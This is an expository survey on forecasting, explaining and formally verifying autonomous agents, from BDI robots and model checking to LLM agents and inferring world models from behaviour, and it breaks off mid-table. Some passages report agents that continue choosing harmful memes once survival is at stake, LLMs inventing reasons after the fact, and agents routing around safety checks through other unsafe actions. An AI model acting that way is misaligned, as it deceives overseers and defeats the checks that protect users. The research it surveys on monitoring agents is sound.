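If the operator asks why the rover went to C instead of B, the Explainer can answer from its record that the sensors reported an obstacle on the way to B, and that the rover is not supposed to hit obstacles. Davidson's problem of telling which of someone's reasons led them to act is much easier here, because the record shows which belief triggered which plan. The explanation is therefore faithful, at least about the choice of plan. Anyone who reads the plans can also see that the rover would have continued to B without the belief about the obstacle. Luckcuck and colleagues had designed this architecture but had not yet built it.

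BDI agents are also easier to forecast because they keep to an intention until a specified condition changes. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends this because "commitment creates predictability". A rover that looked for a better route whenever a sensor reading fluctuated would respond faster to real changes, but its operator would find it harder to predict where it would be in five minutes.

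### Checking every run of the program

Reading the plans works well for one decision, but when dozens of plans can interrupt one another, readers and testers will miss some combinations. Model checking examines all of them by machine. A program's state is everything it has stored at a given moment. The checker starts from the first state, follows one possible next step after another, and goes back to try the alternatives until it finds no new states. If a property holds throughout, the checker has proved it for every possible run. Otherwise, it can show the sequence of steps that led to the failure. This doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem, because the checker only has to check one program with a finite number of states.

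The difficulty for a robot is that its next state also depends on the world, which nobody can model completely. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, deal with this by changing what they try to prove. Instead of proving that nothing bad ever happens, they prove something about the agent's beliefs:

$$\Box\, \neg \text{bad} \qquad \text{becomes} \qquad \Box\, \mathbf{B}_{\text{agent}}\, \neg \text{bad}$$

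The box means "at all future moments" and $\mathbf{B}$ means "the agent believes". Dennis and colleagues describe the new property as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". The formula is slightly stronger than this description, because an agent with no belief either way would satisfy the description but not the formula. Both versions are meant to show that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe.

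To prove this without a model of the world, they assume that anything can happen. They work out which perceptions the agent could ever receive, and the checker tries every combination of them. For example, their cruise-control agent for a car has four yes-or-no perceptions: the distance ahead is safe, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is accelerating, and the driver is braking. The checker therefore tries 16 combinations each time, including one in which the driver brakes and accelerates at once. That combination is worth checking because a faulty sensor could send it.

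The satellite example from Dennis and colleagues shows what such a proof requires. Several small satellites in low Earth orbit must move into formation. Ground stations can see each one for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so the satellites must make many decisions alone. Each has thrusters along the x, y and z axes, and each thruster has two fuel lines so that the agent can switch if one bursts. A separate layer of software turns numbers, such as a fuel pressure of 65.3, into statements, such as "thruster x is broken". All perceptions pass through this layer, so Dennis and colleagues could identify every statement the agent might receive by reading the layer's code.

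In the simplest case, no thruster can fail and the agent's task is to take the middle position in a line. The property they proved is

$$\text{PlanningSucceeds} \wedge \text{PlanExecutionSucceeds} \;\Rightarrow\; \Diamond\, \mathbf{B}\, \text{maintaining(middle)}$$

where the diamond means "at some future moment". If the agent always gets a route when it asks for one, and if following a route always leads it to believe that it has arrived, then it will eventually believe that it is holding the middle position. The cost rose steeply once thrusters could fail:

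| Which thrusters can fail | What the agent eventually believes | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | It is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| Only x, and switching fuel lines always repairs it | It is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| x, y and z | It is holding its position, or it has a broken thruster | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

Dennis and colleagues wanted to verify the stronger property in the second row for all three thrusters, but the number of states became too large. They describe the technique as very slow, and a satellite with three thrusters is a small system. A faster machine than the laptop they used would help, but every extra yes-or-no perception doubles the number of combinations at each step.

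The model checker found errors that tests had missed. The team had already run the satellite program in simulation, with a "gremlin" that caused hardware failures at chosen moments, and on physical models in a laboratory. In one sequence the checker found, news of a broken thruster arrived after the agent had given up the manoeuvre. In another, a thruster that the agent had repaired broke again. A forecaster who relied on the program's good test record would have been wrong about these cases. The programmers added plans to handle them.

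### What the proof leaves out

A proof about an agent's beliefs does not establish that they are true. Dennis and colleagues proved that their cruise-control agent accelerates only when it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. If the sensor overestimates that distance, the agent may accelerate into the car in front without violating the proven property.

False beliefs are a particular worry when they come from a neural network. In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff imagines an investigator asking a self-driving car why it did not stop before hitting a pedestrian. The car answers that another car was close behind and that it could not perform another manoeuvre. After more questions, the investigator finds that the image-processing module had not classified the pedestrian as human, because packages hid part of the person. The car's first answer could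 still be a faithful report of its reasoning, and the accident would not contradict a proof that the car never chooses to hit someone it believes to be a person. The fault was in the image-processing module, which has no beliefs or goals to report.

The proof also leaves out physical effects. A satellite can send the right command to a thruster that then fails to fire. Dennis and colleagues accept these limits and say that any guarantee from their method covers the system's decisions, not its effects on the world. But they argue that every proof about a robot rests on assumptions about the world, and that other methods hide those assumptions inside a complicated model, where even the modellers may overlook them. Their own method states each assumption separately in the theorem, so someone else can check it with a suitable tool.

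In Dennis and colleagues' search-and-rescue example, a robot looks for a person on a grid of nine squares. The model checker establishes that the robot will either believe that it sees the person or eventually believe that it has visited every square. Dennis and colleagues then add the assumptions that the sensors are correct, that the motors are correct and that the person stays still, and it follows that the robot really will find the person. The proof fails without the third assumption, because a person who moves about might never be in the same square as the robot. In the cruise-control case, another research group had already proved, with a tool made for continuous motion, that cars which keep the calculated safe distance do not collide, so Dennis and colleagues only had to show that their agent kept that distance.

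This reply works well when someone can establish the assumption. It works less well for cameras, because "the camera recognises every pedestrian" is false for any real camera system, and a theorem that starts from a false assumption guarantees nothing. An engineer can measure how often the camera is wrong, but the conclusion is then about how often the agent behaves correctly. For example, a proof might show that the delivery robot never enters the road when it believes the light is red. If its camera mistakes red for green once in ten thousand crossings, and the robot then goes, it will probably still enter on red at least once in that many crossings. Dennis and colleagues hoped to extend their method to conclusions about rates. Given sensors and actions that are each 98% reliable, for example, a proof might show that the agent avoids every situation it considers bad in 97% of cases.

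In a safety case, such a proof can support the claim that the agent decides correctly given what it believes. The sensors, the motors and the rule for a safe distance each need separate evidence. The proof is still very useful to an investigator, because a failure must come from one of the listed assumptions or from something the checked version left out.

### Asking the rover in advance

Luckcuck and colleagues also want their rover to answer questions about things it has not done. In their example, a nuclear inspector wants to check that the rover will not choose to break a safety rule, as she might check a human worker. She asks why it can't go to Waypoint X. The Explainer sends the agent the instruction to go to X, and the agent looks for a plan as it would for a real order. The plan fails because the map shows that X is closer to a storage drum than the rover may go, and the Explainer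 gives this as the answer. Luckcuck and colleagues call this procedure a dry run.

The inspector gets a forecast and an explanation from the same reasoning. This is very close to what Hempel and Oppenheim had in mind, because the rule about distance and the position on the map together imply that the rover will not go to X, and would also explain a refusal afterwards. Running a copy of AlphaGo also gives a forecast, but the copy returns only a move. The dry run shows which belief keeps the rover from going, so the inspector can predict that the rover would accept the order if someone moved the drum and updated the map.

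But a single dry run covers only one situation. The answer depends on what the agent believes, so it may change when the map does, and if the map is wrong, the rover may get too close to a drum it believes is elsewhere. The model checker can show that the agent never picks a waypoint it believes is too close, whatever it perceives, and the dry run then lets an inspector who doesn't read temporal logic try particular cases. Because the agent tries to carry out the instruction, something would have to stop the rover from setting off if the order were allowed. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest asking the agent such questions in simulation before connecting it to the robot.

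### Do the explanations help people?

An accurate record of an agent's reasons can be too long to be useful. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, illustrates this with an agent that wants coffee. It can get free but poor coffee in the kitchen with a staff card, better coffee from a colleague called Ann if she is in her office, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. A full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

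- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred using its own card to borrowing one.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

People who ask why an agent did something often have an alternative in mind. If they ask why the agent got its own card *instead of a colleague's*, Winikoff's method shortens the full explanation to a contrastive one by removing every part that doesn't bear on that choice. This leaves only that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. He tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated sets of goals and plans. Beyond about ten parts, full explanations could keep growing while the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length.

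To see whether people benefit, Winikoff ran an online survey with 161 responses. He kept 104 after removing people who failed attention checks or answered questions about trust inconsistently. He randomly assigned participants to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Everyone read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a drone helping with search and rescue. In one scenario, the robot mixes the ingredients by hand. The full explanation was that it wanted to make pancake mix, wanted to make pancakes and had no mixer, while the contrastive explanation was only that it had no mixer.

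People who read contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who read full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 against 3.0 for the pancake robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. They felt they understood the system better in only one of six scenarios, and six tests at the 5% level have about a 26% chance of producing at least one such result by luck. When Winikoff showed participants both kinds side by side, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the rest.

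Neither kind of explanation produced more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read none. In one, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and in the other, the drone flew towards a charging station because its battery was low. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off. The drone's explanation may also have raised new doubts because it covered the lack of new requests but not what would happen to the responder the drone had already agreed to guide.

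The survey measured trust and the feeling of understanding, not whether people could predict what the robot or the drone would do next. People can feel that they understand a system without being able to predict its actions. The systems also acted sensibly in all six scenarios, so we can't tell from the results whether an explanation would help someone notice an agent that is about to do something wrong.

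*Influence of shared information on predictability in human-agent teams* (Nagy, Verhagen and colleagues, 2021), a student project at Delft University of Technology, measured people's predictions of an agent. Researchers at Delft had proposed that explainability makes an agent predictable, but no experiment had tested the claim. Twenty-seven people each played a computer game with an artificial teammate, in which they had to find coloured blocks in a set of rooms and deliver them in the right order. The agent had four versions, which reported what it knew about the rooms and blocks, its actions, both, or both with explanations of its actions. The experimenter paused the game at set moments and asked, for example, which room the agent would go to next. Afterwards the players rated how predictable the agent had felt.

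| What the agent shared | Correct predictions | Felt predictability (out of 5) | Time to finish (game steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 82% | 4.1 | 734 |
| Actions | 89% | 4.2 | 766 |
| Knowledge and actions | 85% | 3.9 | 738 |
| Knowledge, actions and explanations | 89% | 4.1 | 920 |

Neither the accuracy nor the ratings differed significantly between the versions. The report gives a p-value of 1.31 for accuracy, which is impossible, but its other figures imply a value of about 0.87, so the difference is still not significant. The players whose agent explained itself took the longest, possibly because they had more to read.

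The experiment had little chance of detecting a benefit from explanations, though. Each version had only six or seven players, and their scores varied by about 17 percentage points. Explanations would have had to raise accuracy by roughly 25 points for a test this small to be likely to detect the effect. Players without explanations were already right at least 82% of the time, which left at most 18 points to gain. Nagy and colleagues thought the game was too easy, because people could predict the agent correctly before it had sent any messages. The study also had no silent agent as a baseline.

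Its data do show that how predictable people find the agent can differ from how accurately they predict it. The correlation between the two was only about 0.47. People who already knew the game rated the agent 4.4 for predictability, while people with no background in computer science rated it 3.8. Nagy and colleagues call this difference their most prominent finding. But the report doesn't compare how accurately the two groups predicted the agent, so experience may have helped people forecast it or only made them feel at ease with it.

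### Putting a language model inside

Many newer agents use a language model to decide what to do. In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied BDI ideas to these agents, but often without the readable plans that made the rover easy to forecast. *From Blueprint to Reality* (2026) simulates how people in a community influence one another. Each agent has beliefs, desires and intentions, and a language model turns them into an action. An observer can read the beliefs, but no guard shows which action will follow from them.

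*MemeEconomy* (2026) has agents write down their beliefs, desires and intentions each time they choose a meme to post. The belief entry includes whether the agent acknowledges that a meme is harmful. The researchers use these entries to look for agents that acknowledge harm when little is at stake but, once their survival in the game depends on popularity, stop acknowledging it and keep choosing harmful memes. They treat the entries as behaviour to compare with the choices, not as the true causes, because language models often make up reasons afterwards. Simulatability tests measure whether such statements help anyone predict a model.

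Another approach uses a language model but keeps explicit rules for how the agent acts on its output. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* proposes that the model suggest beliefs and draft plans, while ordinary code decides when to adopt or drop a plan. The code might, for instance, adopt a plan only after a person has approved it. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026) similarly places contracts around decisions, including those that a language model makes. The method of Dennis and colleagues would suit this arrangement, because a checker could treat the model's suggestions as another perception that might take any value. It could then prove that the agent never carries out an unapproved plan, although it could not predict which plans the model will suggest. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) covers the possibility that a language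 model adds new plans to the library itself, in which case an old proof no longer applies and someone has to run the checker again.

Researchers can also apply model checking directly to a language model's choices, at least in very small worlds. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents a tool that describes a situation to the model in words, reads an action from its reply, works out which situations can follow, and repeats this until it has covered every situation the model can reach. A checker then computes the exact probability of a bad outcome. In one test, the model steers across a frozen lake of sixteen squares, some of them holes, and slips sideways two times out of three. Its whole behaviour there consists of at most sixteen replies. The method works only if the model has no memory of earlier steps and always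 gives the same reply to the same prompt. It doesn't use the model's reasons, so it provides a complete record of what the model does but no explanation. Unlike the satellite proof, it covers what happens in the world, which is possible only because the researchers wrote that world themselves.

Most work on agents with real tools focuses on checking actions as they occur. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, a program that restricts a language model's output so that its actions obey rules about their order. For example, a developer could require an agent to verify a customer's identity before opening an account record. The paper reports that agents obeyed the rules in 100% of cases, though this result comes from its own evaluation of the tool. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) likewise checks messages between agents as they negotiate, without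 a proof covering all possible states, because full model checking would be too slow for live use. Such checks can help predict that an agent will not take a prohibited action, but not what it will do instead.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies of such methods, shows that this gap can matter a great deal. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, a safety check stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. Dantas and colleagues conclude that no system yet gives a formally grounded guarantee of safety for a whole task. They also rate the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims as very weak, and the 5% figure comes from a single study.

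They think the main bottleneck is writing down what the agent must not do. The rover's programmers can state a minimum distance from a drum in one line of code, but companies usually give language-model agents their rules in ordinary prose. Someone has to translate those rules into logic before a checker can use them. On one benchmark, language models produced translations with the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. A proof based on an incorrect translation could be valid but about the wrong rule.

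## A medical agent known only by its behaviour

The rover's operator could read its beliefs and plans, but many people who depend on an agent can see only what it does and what happens afterwards. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much such an observer can know about the agent's choices in a new situation. They make the task easier than usual by assuming that the observer has an unlimited record of the agent's actions and their outcomes, knows its goal, and knows that it always picks the action it expects to achieve that goal best. Dennett's intentional stance therefore fits this agent perfectly, but the observer may still be unable to predict which of two actions it will take.

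### Two treatments and five types of patient

In the main example, an agent chooses between two treatments for a disease, treatment 0 and treatment 1. Each patient either recovers or stays ill, and their blood pressure is either controlled or not. A factor that covers things like fitness and attitudes to health divides the patients into five equally common types. Nobody can see a patient's type, but the agent has learned exactly how often each combination of blood pressure and recovery follows each treatment.

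Doctors now want to use the agent for patients who also take a second drug that controls every patient's blood pressure. The second drug changes nothing for patients whose pressure was already controlled. For the others, there is no record of what either treatment does once their pressure is controlled. The agent's choice therefore depends on its world model, its internal representation of how its actions cause outcomes. The table shows two world models that fit the record equally well (1 means the patient recovers).

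| Type | Pressure without the second drug | Recorded: treatment 0 | Recorded: treatment 1 | Second drug, model A: treatment 0 | Second drug, model A: treatment 1 | Second drug, model B: treatment 0 | Second drug, model B: treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controlled | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Not controlled | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Not controlled | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
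| 4 | Controlled | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Not controlled | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An agent with model A expects 20% of patients on the second drug to recover with treatment 0 and 80% with treatment 1, so it chooses treatment 1. An agent with model B expects 80% to recover with treatment 0 and 40% with treatment 1, so it chooses treatment 0. The two agents behave identically in the original clinic, so an observer could not learn which one the hospital has by watching it there.

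Among the patients whose pressure was controlled all along, everyone recovered with treatment 1 and only half did with treatment 0. This may not hold for the other patients, because the fitness that keeps the first group's pressure down may also be what makes treatment 1 work for them. The second drug would then control the other patients' pressure without making them fit, as happens in model B.

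### What the record can rule out

Bellot and colleagues call an agent grounded in an environment if its beliefs about the effects of every available decision match the real effects there. With $V$ for all the variables, $P_d$ for the real probabilities after decision $d$ and $\hat P_d$ for the agent's, grounding means that

$$\hat P_d(V) = P_d(V) \quad \text{for every decision } d$$

The treatment agent is grounded in the original clinic whichever of the two models it has. An agent is weakly predictable under a given change if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it is not the best choice under any world model that fits the record. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. With only two treatments, weak and strong predictability are equivalent. With more, weak predictability can be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous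 decision.

Whether the observer can rule out either treatment depends on what the agent could expect from each. With treatment 1, 40% of all patients (types 1 and 4) had controlled pressure and recovered, and the second drug won't change that. The record doesn't show what would happen to the other 60%, whose pressure was not controlled, so the agent may expect anything from 40% to 100% of patients to recover. With treatment 0, only type 4 had controlled pressure and recovered, so the range is 20% to 80%.

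The preference gap $\Delta_{1>0}$ is how much more the agent expects from treatment 1 than from treatment 0. It is smallest if treatment 1 does as badly as possible and treatment 0 as well as possible:

$$\min \Delta_{1>0} = 0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4 \qquad\qquad \min \Delta_{0>1} = 0.2 - 1.0 = -0.8$$

Both numbers are negative, whereas a positive one would have ruled out the other treatment. The record still narrows the possible range of treatment 1's lead, from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8.

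Theorem 1 in the paper generalises this calculation. It lets the agent see some facts $c$ about the patient before deciding, and supposes that an outside change fixes some variables at values $z$. The utility $Y$ runs from 0 to 1. For each decision $d$, let $k_d$ be the share of recorded cases in which both $c$ and $z$ held, $m_d$ the average utility in those cases, and $u_d$ the share of cases in which $z$ did not hold. The observer can rule out decision $d^*$ if and only if there is another decision $d$ for which

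$$\frac{m_d\,k_d}{k_d+u_d} \;>\; \frac{m_{d^*}\,k_{d^*}+u_{d^*}}{k_{d^*}+u_{d^*}}$$

The first fraction is the least the agent could expect from $d$, and the second is the most it could expect from $d^*$. If the agent sees no facts about the patient, both denominators equal 1 and the test reduces to the subtraction above. The observer can compute every term from the record. If the inequality fails for every alternative to $d^*$, then some world model that fits the record would make $d^*$ a best choice, so no analysis of the same data could rule out $d^*$.

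The forecast depends heavily on how common the new condition already was. Suppose that a share $q$ of the original patients had controlled pressure and that, as before, all of them recovered with treatment 1 and half recovered with treatment 0. The agent must expect a recovery rate of at least $q$ from treatment 1 and at most $q/2 + (1-q)$ from treatment 0. Treatment 1 is certain to have the higher expected rate if $q$ exceeds two thirds, but in the example $q$ is only 0.4, which is too low to guarantee this.

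These bounds are guarantees and don't take into account how plausible each model is. A cardiologist might find model B far-fetched and bet that the agent will choose treatment 1. That could be sensible, but it relies on medical knowledge that isn't in the record and assumes that the agent has learned the same thing. Suppose the observer knew that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery, and that the agent's world model includes this fact. Then the patients with controlled pressure would be representative of everyone, and the agent would expect 100% to recover with treatment 1 and 50% with treatment 0. Knowing this one fact about the agent's world model would let the observer predict its choice with certainty, which even an unlimited record of its behaviour would not. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker assumption of this kind, in which a third measured variable accounts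 for the link between blood pressure and recovery, also narrows the bounds.

### Several clinics and vague warnings

Training in several environments makes an agent easier to predict. Suppose the new patients take one drug that controls blood pressure and another that controls blood sugar. In an ordinary clinic, 40% of patients have controlled pressure and 50% have controlled sugar. If the two are unrelated, 20% have both, and the observer doesn't know how the remaining 80% would respond. Now suppose the agent has also learned the effects of its treatments in a clinic where everyone takes the pressure drug. Half of the patients there have both under control, so the unknown share falls to 50%. Theorem 2 lets the observer compute bounds from every environment the agent has mastered and keep the tightest ones.

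Vague information about a change has the opposite effect. By Theorem 3, if the agent learns that something about blood pressure will be different, but not what, the observer can't rule out anything, whatever the record contains. For example, the agent might expect every patient's pressure to switch from controlled to uncontrolled, or the other way round. None of the recorded outcomes would then apply to anyone, and the agent could expect one treatment always to work and the other always to fail.

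Knowing something about the new patients helps, but not always enough to predict the agent's choice. In another example, the hospital moves the agent to older patients, 90% of whom have high blood pressure, compared with 40% of patients in training. (Bellot and colleagues earlier call this value improved pressure, but the arithmetic is the same.) The agent and the observer know the new percentage but not what causes it. For patients with high blood pressure, the lower bounds are then −0.55 for treatment 1's lead and −1 for treatment 0's, so the agent might still choose either.

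A safety case for this agent could use the record to support treating patients like those in the original clinic, but not patients on the second drug. The hospital would need other evidence for them. It could, for instance, give the agent descriptions of such patients and note which treatments it recommends before any patient is treated.

### Fairness, harm and proxy goals

Some of an agent's beliefs stay hidden even in the environment where it trained. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether the agent regards a treatment decision as fair to women. On the definition that Bellot and colleagues adopt, the agent does so if it expects the same outcome for a woman as it would if that same woman had been a man. The fairness gap $\Upsilon$ is the difference between these two expectations. Theorem 5 shows that the record limits it only to

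$$-r \;\le\; \Upsilon \;\le\; 1-r$$

where $r$ is the recovery rate among women who received that treatment. If that rate is 70%, the gap may be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. This range always has a width of 1 and always includes 0, because the record shows how women fared but never how the same women would have fared as men. An observer can therefore never conclude from behaviour that the agent regards its decision as unfair, or that it regards it as nearly fair. The hospital can still count how often men and women receive each treatment and how many recover, which is what many people mean by checking for unfairness.

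The paper also bounds how much harm the agent expects to cause, where a treatment harms a patient who doesn't recover but would have with the default, treatment 0. The printed formula can't be right, because it gives the maximum possible harm when both treatments always work. But recovery rates do limit harm. If 40% of patients recover with treatment 0, switching everyone to treatment 1 cannot harm more than 40% of them.

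So far, the observer has known exactly what the agent is trying to achieve. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that has learned a proxy, its own measure of health $Y^*$, which usually agrees with the recorded recovery $Y$. They assume that when a patient recovers, the proxy also counts the patient as healthy with probability at least $\alpha$. The bounds become

$$\Delta_{1>0} \ge \alpha \times 0.4 - 1 \qquad\qquad \Delta_{0>1} \ge \alpha \times 0.2 - 1$$

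which gives −0.64 and −0.82 for $\alpha = 0.9$. Bellot and colleagues take this as a sign that behaviour can still be informative when an agent pursues a proxy. But these bounds can never be positive, even if $\alpha$ is 1, so this assumption alone never lets the observer rule out a treatment. It leaves open how often the proxy counts patients who are still ill as healthy, and an agent that does this often enough could prefer either treatment. An observer would also need evidence that the agent rarely makes this mistake.

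Small errors in the agent's beliefs matter less. Bellot and colleagues let its probabilities for each treatment differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total variation, so it may misplace up to a tenth of the patients. They used random sampling to estimate bounds of −0.55 and −0.88. Misplacing a tenth of the patients in the worst possible way gives −0.6 and −0.9, which the sampling didn't quite reach.

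Real agents are also harder to forecast than this one because the theory has limits. It requires a consistent world model without feedback loops, but a real patient's blood pressure and treatment affect each other over weeks. It also does not account for the uncertainty left by a finite record.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Other results by some of the same researchers seem to contradict this one. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an observer can reconstruct an agent's causal model of its environment from the agent's choices alone, if the agent keeps choosing well under a large set of changes to that environment. A causal model specifies which variables affect which, and so what would happen if someone intervened on any of them.

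Their method looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Applied to the treatment agent, it might work as follows. The doctors say that a patient is on the second drug with probability $p$, and ask for a recommendation. Without the drug, treatment 1 leads by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. An agent with model B expects treatment 1 to trail by 0.4 with the drug, so it switches to treatment 0 when

$$0.2\,(1-p) = 0.4\,p, \quad \text{that is, at } p = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

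An observer who finds this switching point by trying different values of $p$ can calculate the −0.4 from it. An agent with model A would recommend treatment 1 for every $p$. By asking enough such questions, about changes to every relevant variable, the observer can recover the whole causal model, including relations between variables that the agent never observes directly. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than the best ones, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may lack some weak causal links. The proof covers only tasks in which the best decision depends on the environment and the decision does not affect the utility through changes to the environment. Assessing a patient's risk is such a task, but steering a robot through a series of situations is not, although Richens and Everitt expect they could extend the proof to it. Within these limits, the proof holds for almost all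 tasks. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as when a variable changes how widely outcomes vary but not their average, and so never affects which choice is best.

Richens and Everitt give an example very close to the second drug. A doctor moves to a ward where the patients have already received some other treatment, and must assess their risks without being able to experiment. To do this well on every such ward, the doctor, or an agent in the doctor's place, must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. But Bellot and colleagues assume only that their agent did well on the old ward.

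Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, obtained a related result by varying the agent's goals instead of its environment. Their agent can pursue sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals, and its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. An observer gives it either-or goals and notes which option it pursues. For example, someone could ask a maintenance robot either to have a certain repair succeed at most six times in ten attempts, or to have it succeed at least seven times. A competent robot goes for the likelier option, so by moving the threshold the observer learns how likely the robot's policy implies the repair is to work. If an action leads from one state to another with probability $P$, the observer's estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

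$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If an outcome has an even chance of occurring and the agent is as good as possible at goals with 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 would require an agent that is as good as possible at goals with 5,001 steps. Relative to an event's probability, the guarantee is weakest for rare events. If an action has a one in a thousand chance of causing an accident, the bound for 51 steps is about 0.006, which is six times that chance. The recovered model may therefore miss the events that a safety case most needs to cover.

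In practice the method may work better than the bound suggests. Richens and colleagues tested it in a random artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the bound useless, but the average error of the recovered models was still low and fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. However, Richens and colleagues also prove that no method can recover even rough probabilities from the choices of an agent that considers only the immediate result of each action. The treatment agent, which makes one decision per patient, looks a lot like such an agent.

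These results are compatible with the bounds of Bellot and colleagues because they start from different information:

| | Where the agent chooses well | What the observer uses | What the observer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellot and colleagues | In the environments where it trained | Outcomes of every decision there | Limits on its preferences elsewhere |
| Richens and Everitt | Under a large set of known changes | Its choice under each change | A causal model |
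| Richens and colleagues | In one environment, for many long goals | Its choice for each goal | What probably follows each action there |

Varying the goals in one environment would not show what the treatment agent does with the second drug. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can be perfect at every goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. Used in the original clinic, their method would at best recover the probabilities that grounding already provides, which fit both model A and model B. Varying the environment would settle the question, but by then the observer would already have seen what the agent chooses for patients on the second drug. The recovered causal model would still be useful, because it also supports forecasts for untried goals and combinations of changes.

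Richens and colleagues estimate how the environment actually works, which may differ from what the agent believes. They can do this only because the agent is good at its task. To forecast the agent's mistakes, an observer needs the agent's own world model, including its errors. Richens and colleagues show that their method recovers this model too, if we assume that the agent has one and chooses almost as well as possible according to it. This assumption is weaker than assuming competence in the real world, but it is harder to check from outside.

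Later papers relax other conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings or act partly at random, and to agents with a narrower range of skills. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that the earlier proofs all rely on giving the agent an explicit label for the task or environment and comparing its responses to different labels. It studies agents that get no label and have to work out their situation from experience. Any world model must then be in the agent's memory, and an observer can no longer find it by changing the label.

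### Why behaviour does not reveal goals

An observer who doesn't know the agent's goal must also infer it from the agent's behaviour, a task called inverse reinforcement learning. The goal is represented as a reward function, which scores actions and situations. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted in 2000 that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that watching the agent behave optimally in enough different environments can remove most of the remaining ambiguity.

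That remedy assumes that the agent chooses optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped this assumption. They describe an agent as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is its reward function and $p$ is its planner, the procedure that turns rewards into behaviour, including any biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy $\pi = p(R)$, meaning what the agent does in each situation. For any policy and any reward function at all, there is a planner that connects them. Suppose, for example, that the treatment agent usually picks the treatment that heals more patients. All of these descriptions fit:

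- It wants to heal patients and plans well.
- It wants to harm patients and plans so badly that it always picks the worst action for that purpose.
- It wants nothing and follows a fixed list of responses.
- It wants only to perform, in each situation, the action it does perform.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't justify ruling out the last three descriptions, which most people would reject as needlessly strange. They measure a description's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The description with reversed goals and a reversed planner adds only two minus signs to the sensible one, so it is about as simple. The descriptions with a fixed list or an empty goal are simpler still, because a realistic account of somebody's goals and biases contains more information than their behaviour alone. The argument depends on the programming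 language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible description is the shortest, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no reasonable language would have this feature.

This result is a less serious problem for forecasting than for helping an agent, or a person, get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the complete policy, and so can predict every action without knowing the goal. The descriptions lead to different forecasts only when something about the agent changes. If engineers improved the treatment agent's planning, it would heal more patients if it wanted to heal them, but start harming them if it wanted to harm them.

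People infer each other's goals, and they often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about goals and planning that they did not get from observation alone. They think a machine would need similar assumptions built in. Those assumptions may not fit artificial agents, since they come from people's experience of one another.

### Attempts to infer intentions

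Researchers have nevertheless built tools that guess an agent's intentions from its actions, and some have checked the guesses against what the agent did next. In *Understanding Your Agent*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) asked a language model to explain the actions of agents in a simulated search-and-rescue mission and then predict their next actions. The agents, a medic who could treat victims and an engineer who could clear rubble, moved through 20 rooms. In different runs, they explored every room before going back to help, dealt with rubble and victims as soon as they found them, or followed a fixed route and ignored both.

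The language model always received a general description of the mission. In one condition, it also received a short list of rules from a decision tree that the researchers had trained to imitate the agent, but not a full description of the current situation. In another, it received a sample of the agent's past situations and actions. In the third, it received no such extra information, only the current situation. These were the results for agents on a fixed route:

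| Extra information | Identified the strategy | Predicted the next action | Gave the right reason for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from the decision tree | 80% | 40% | 25% |
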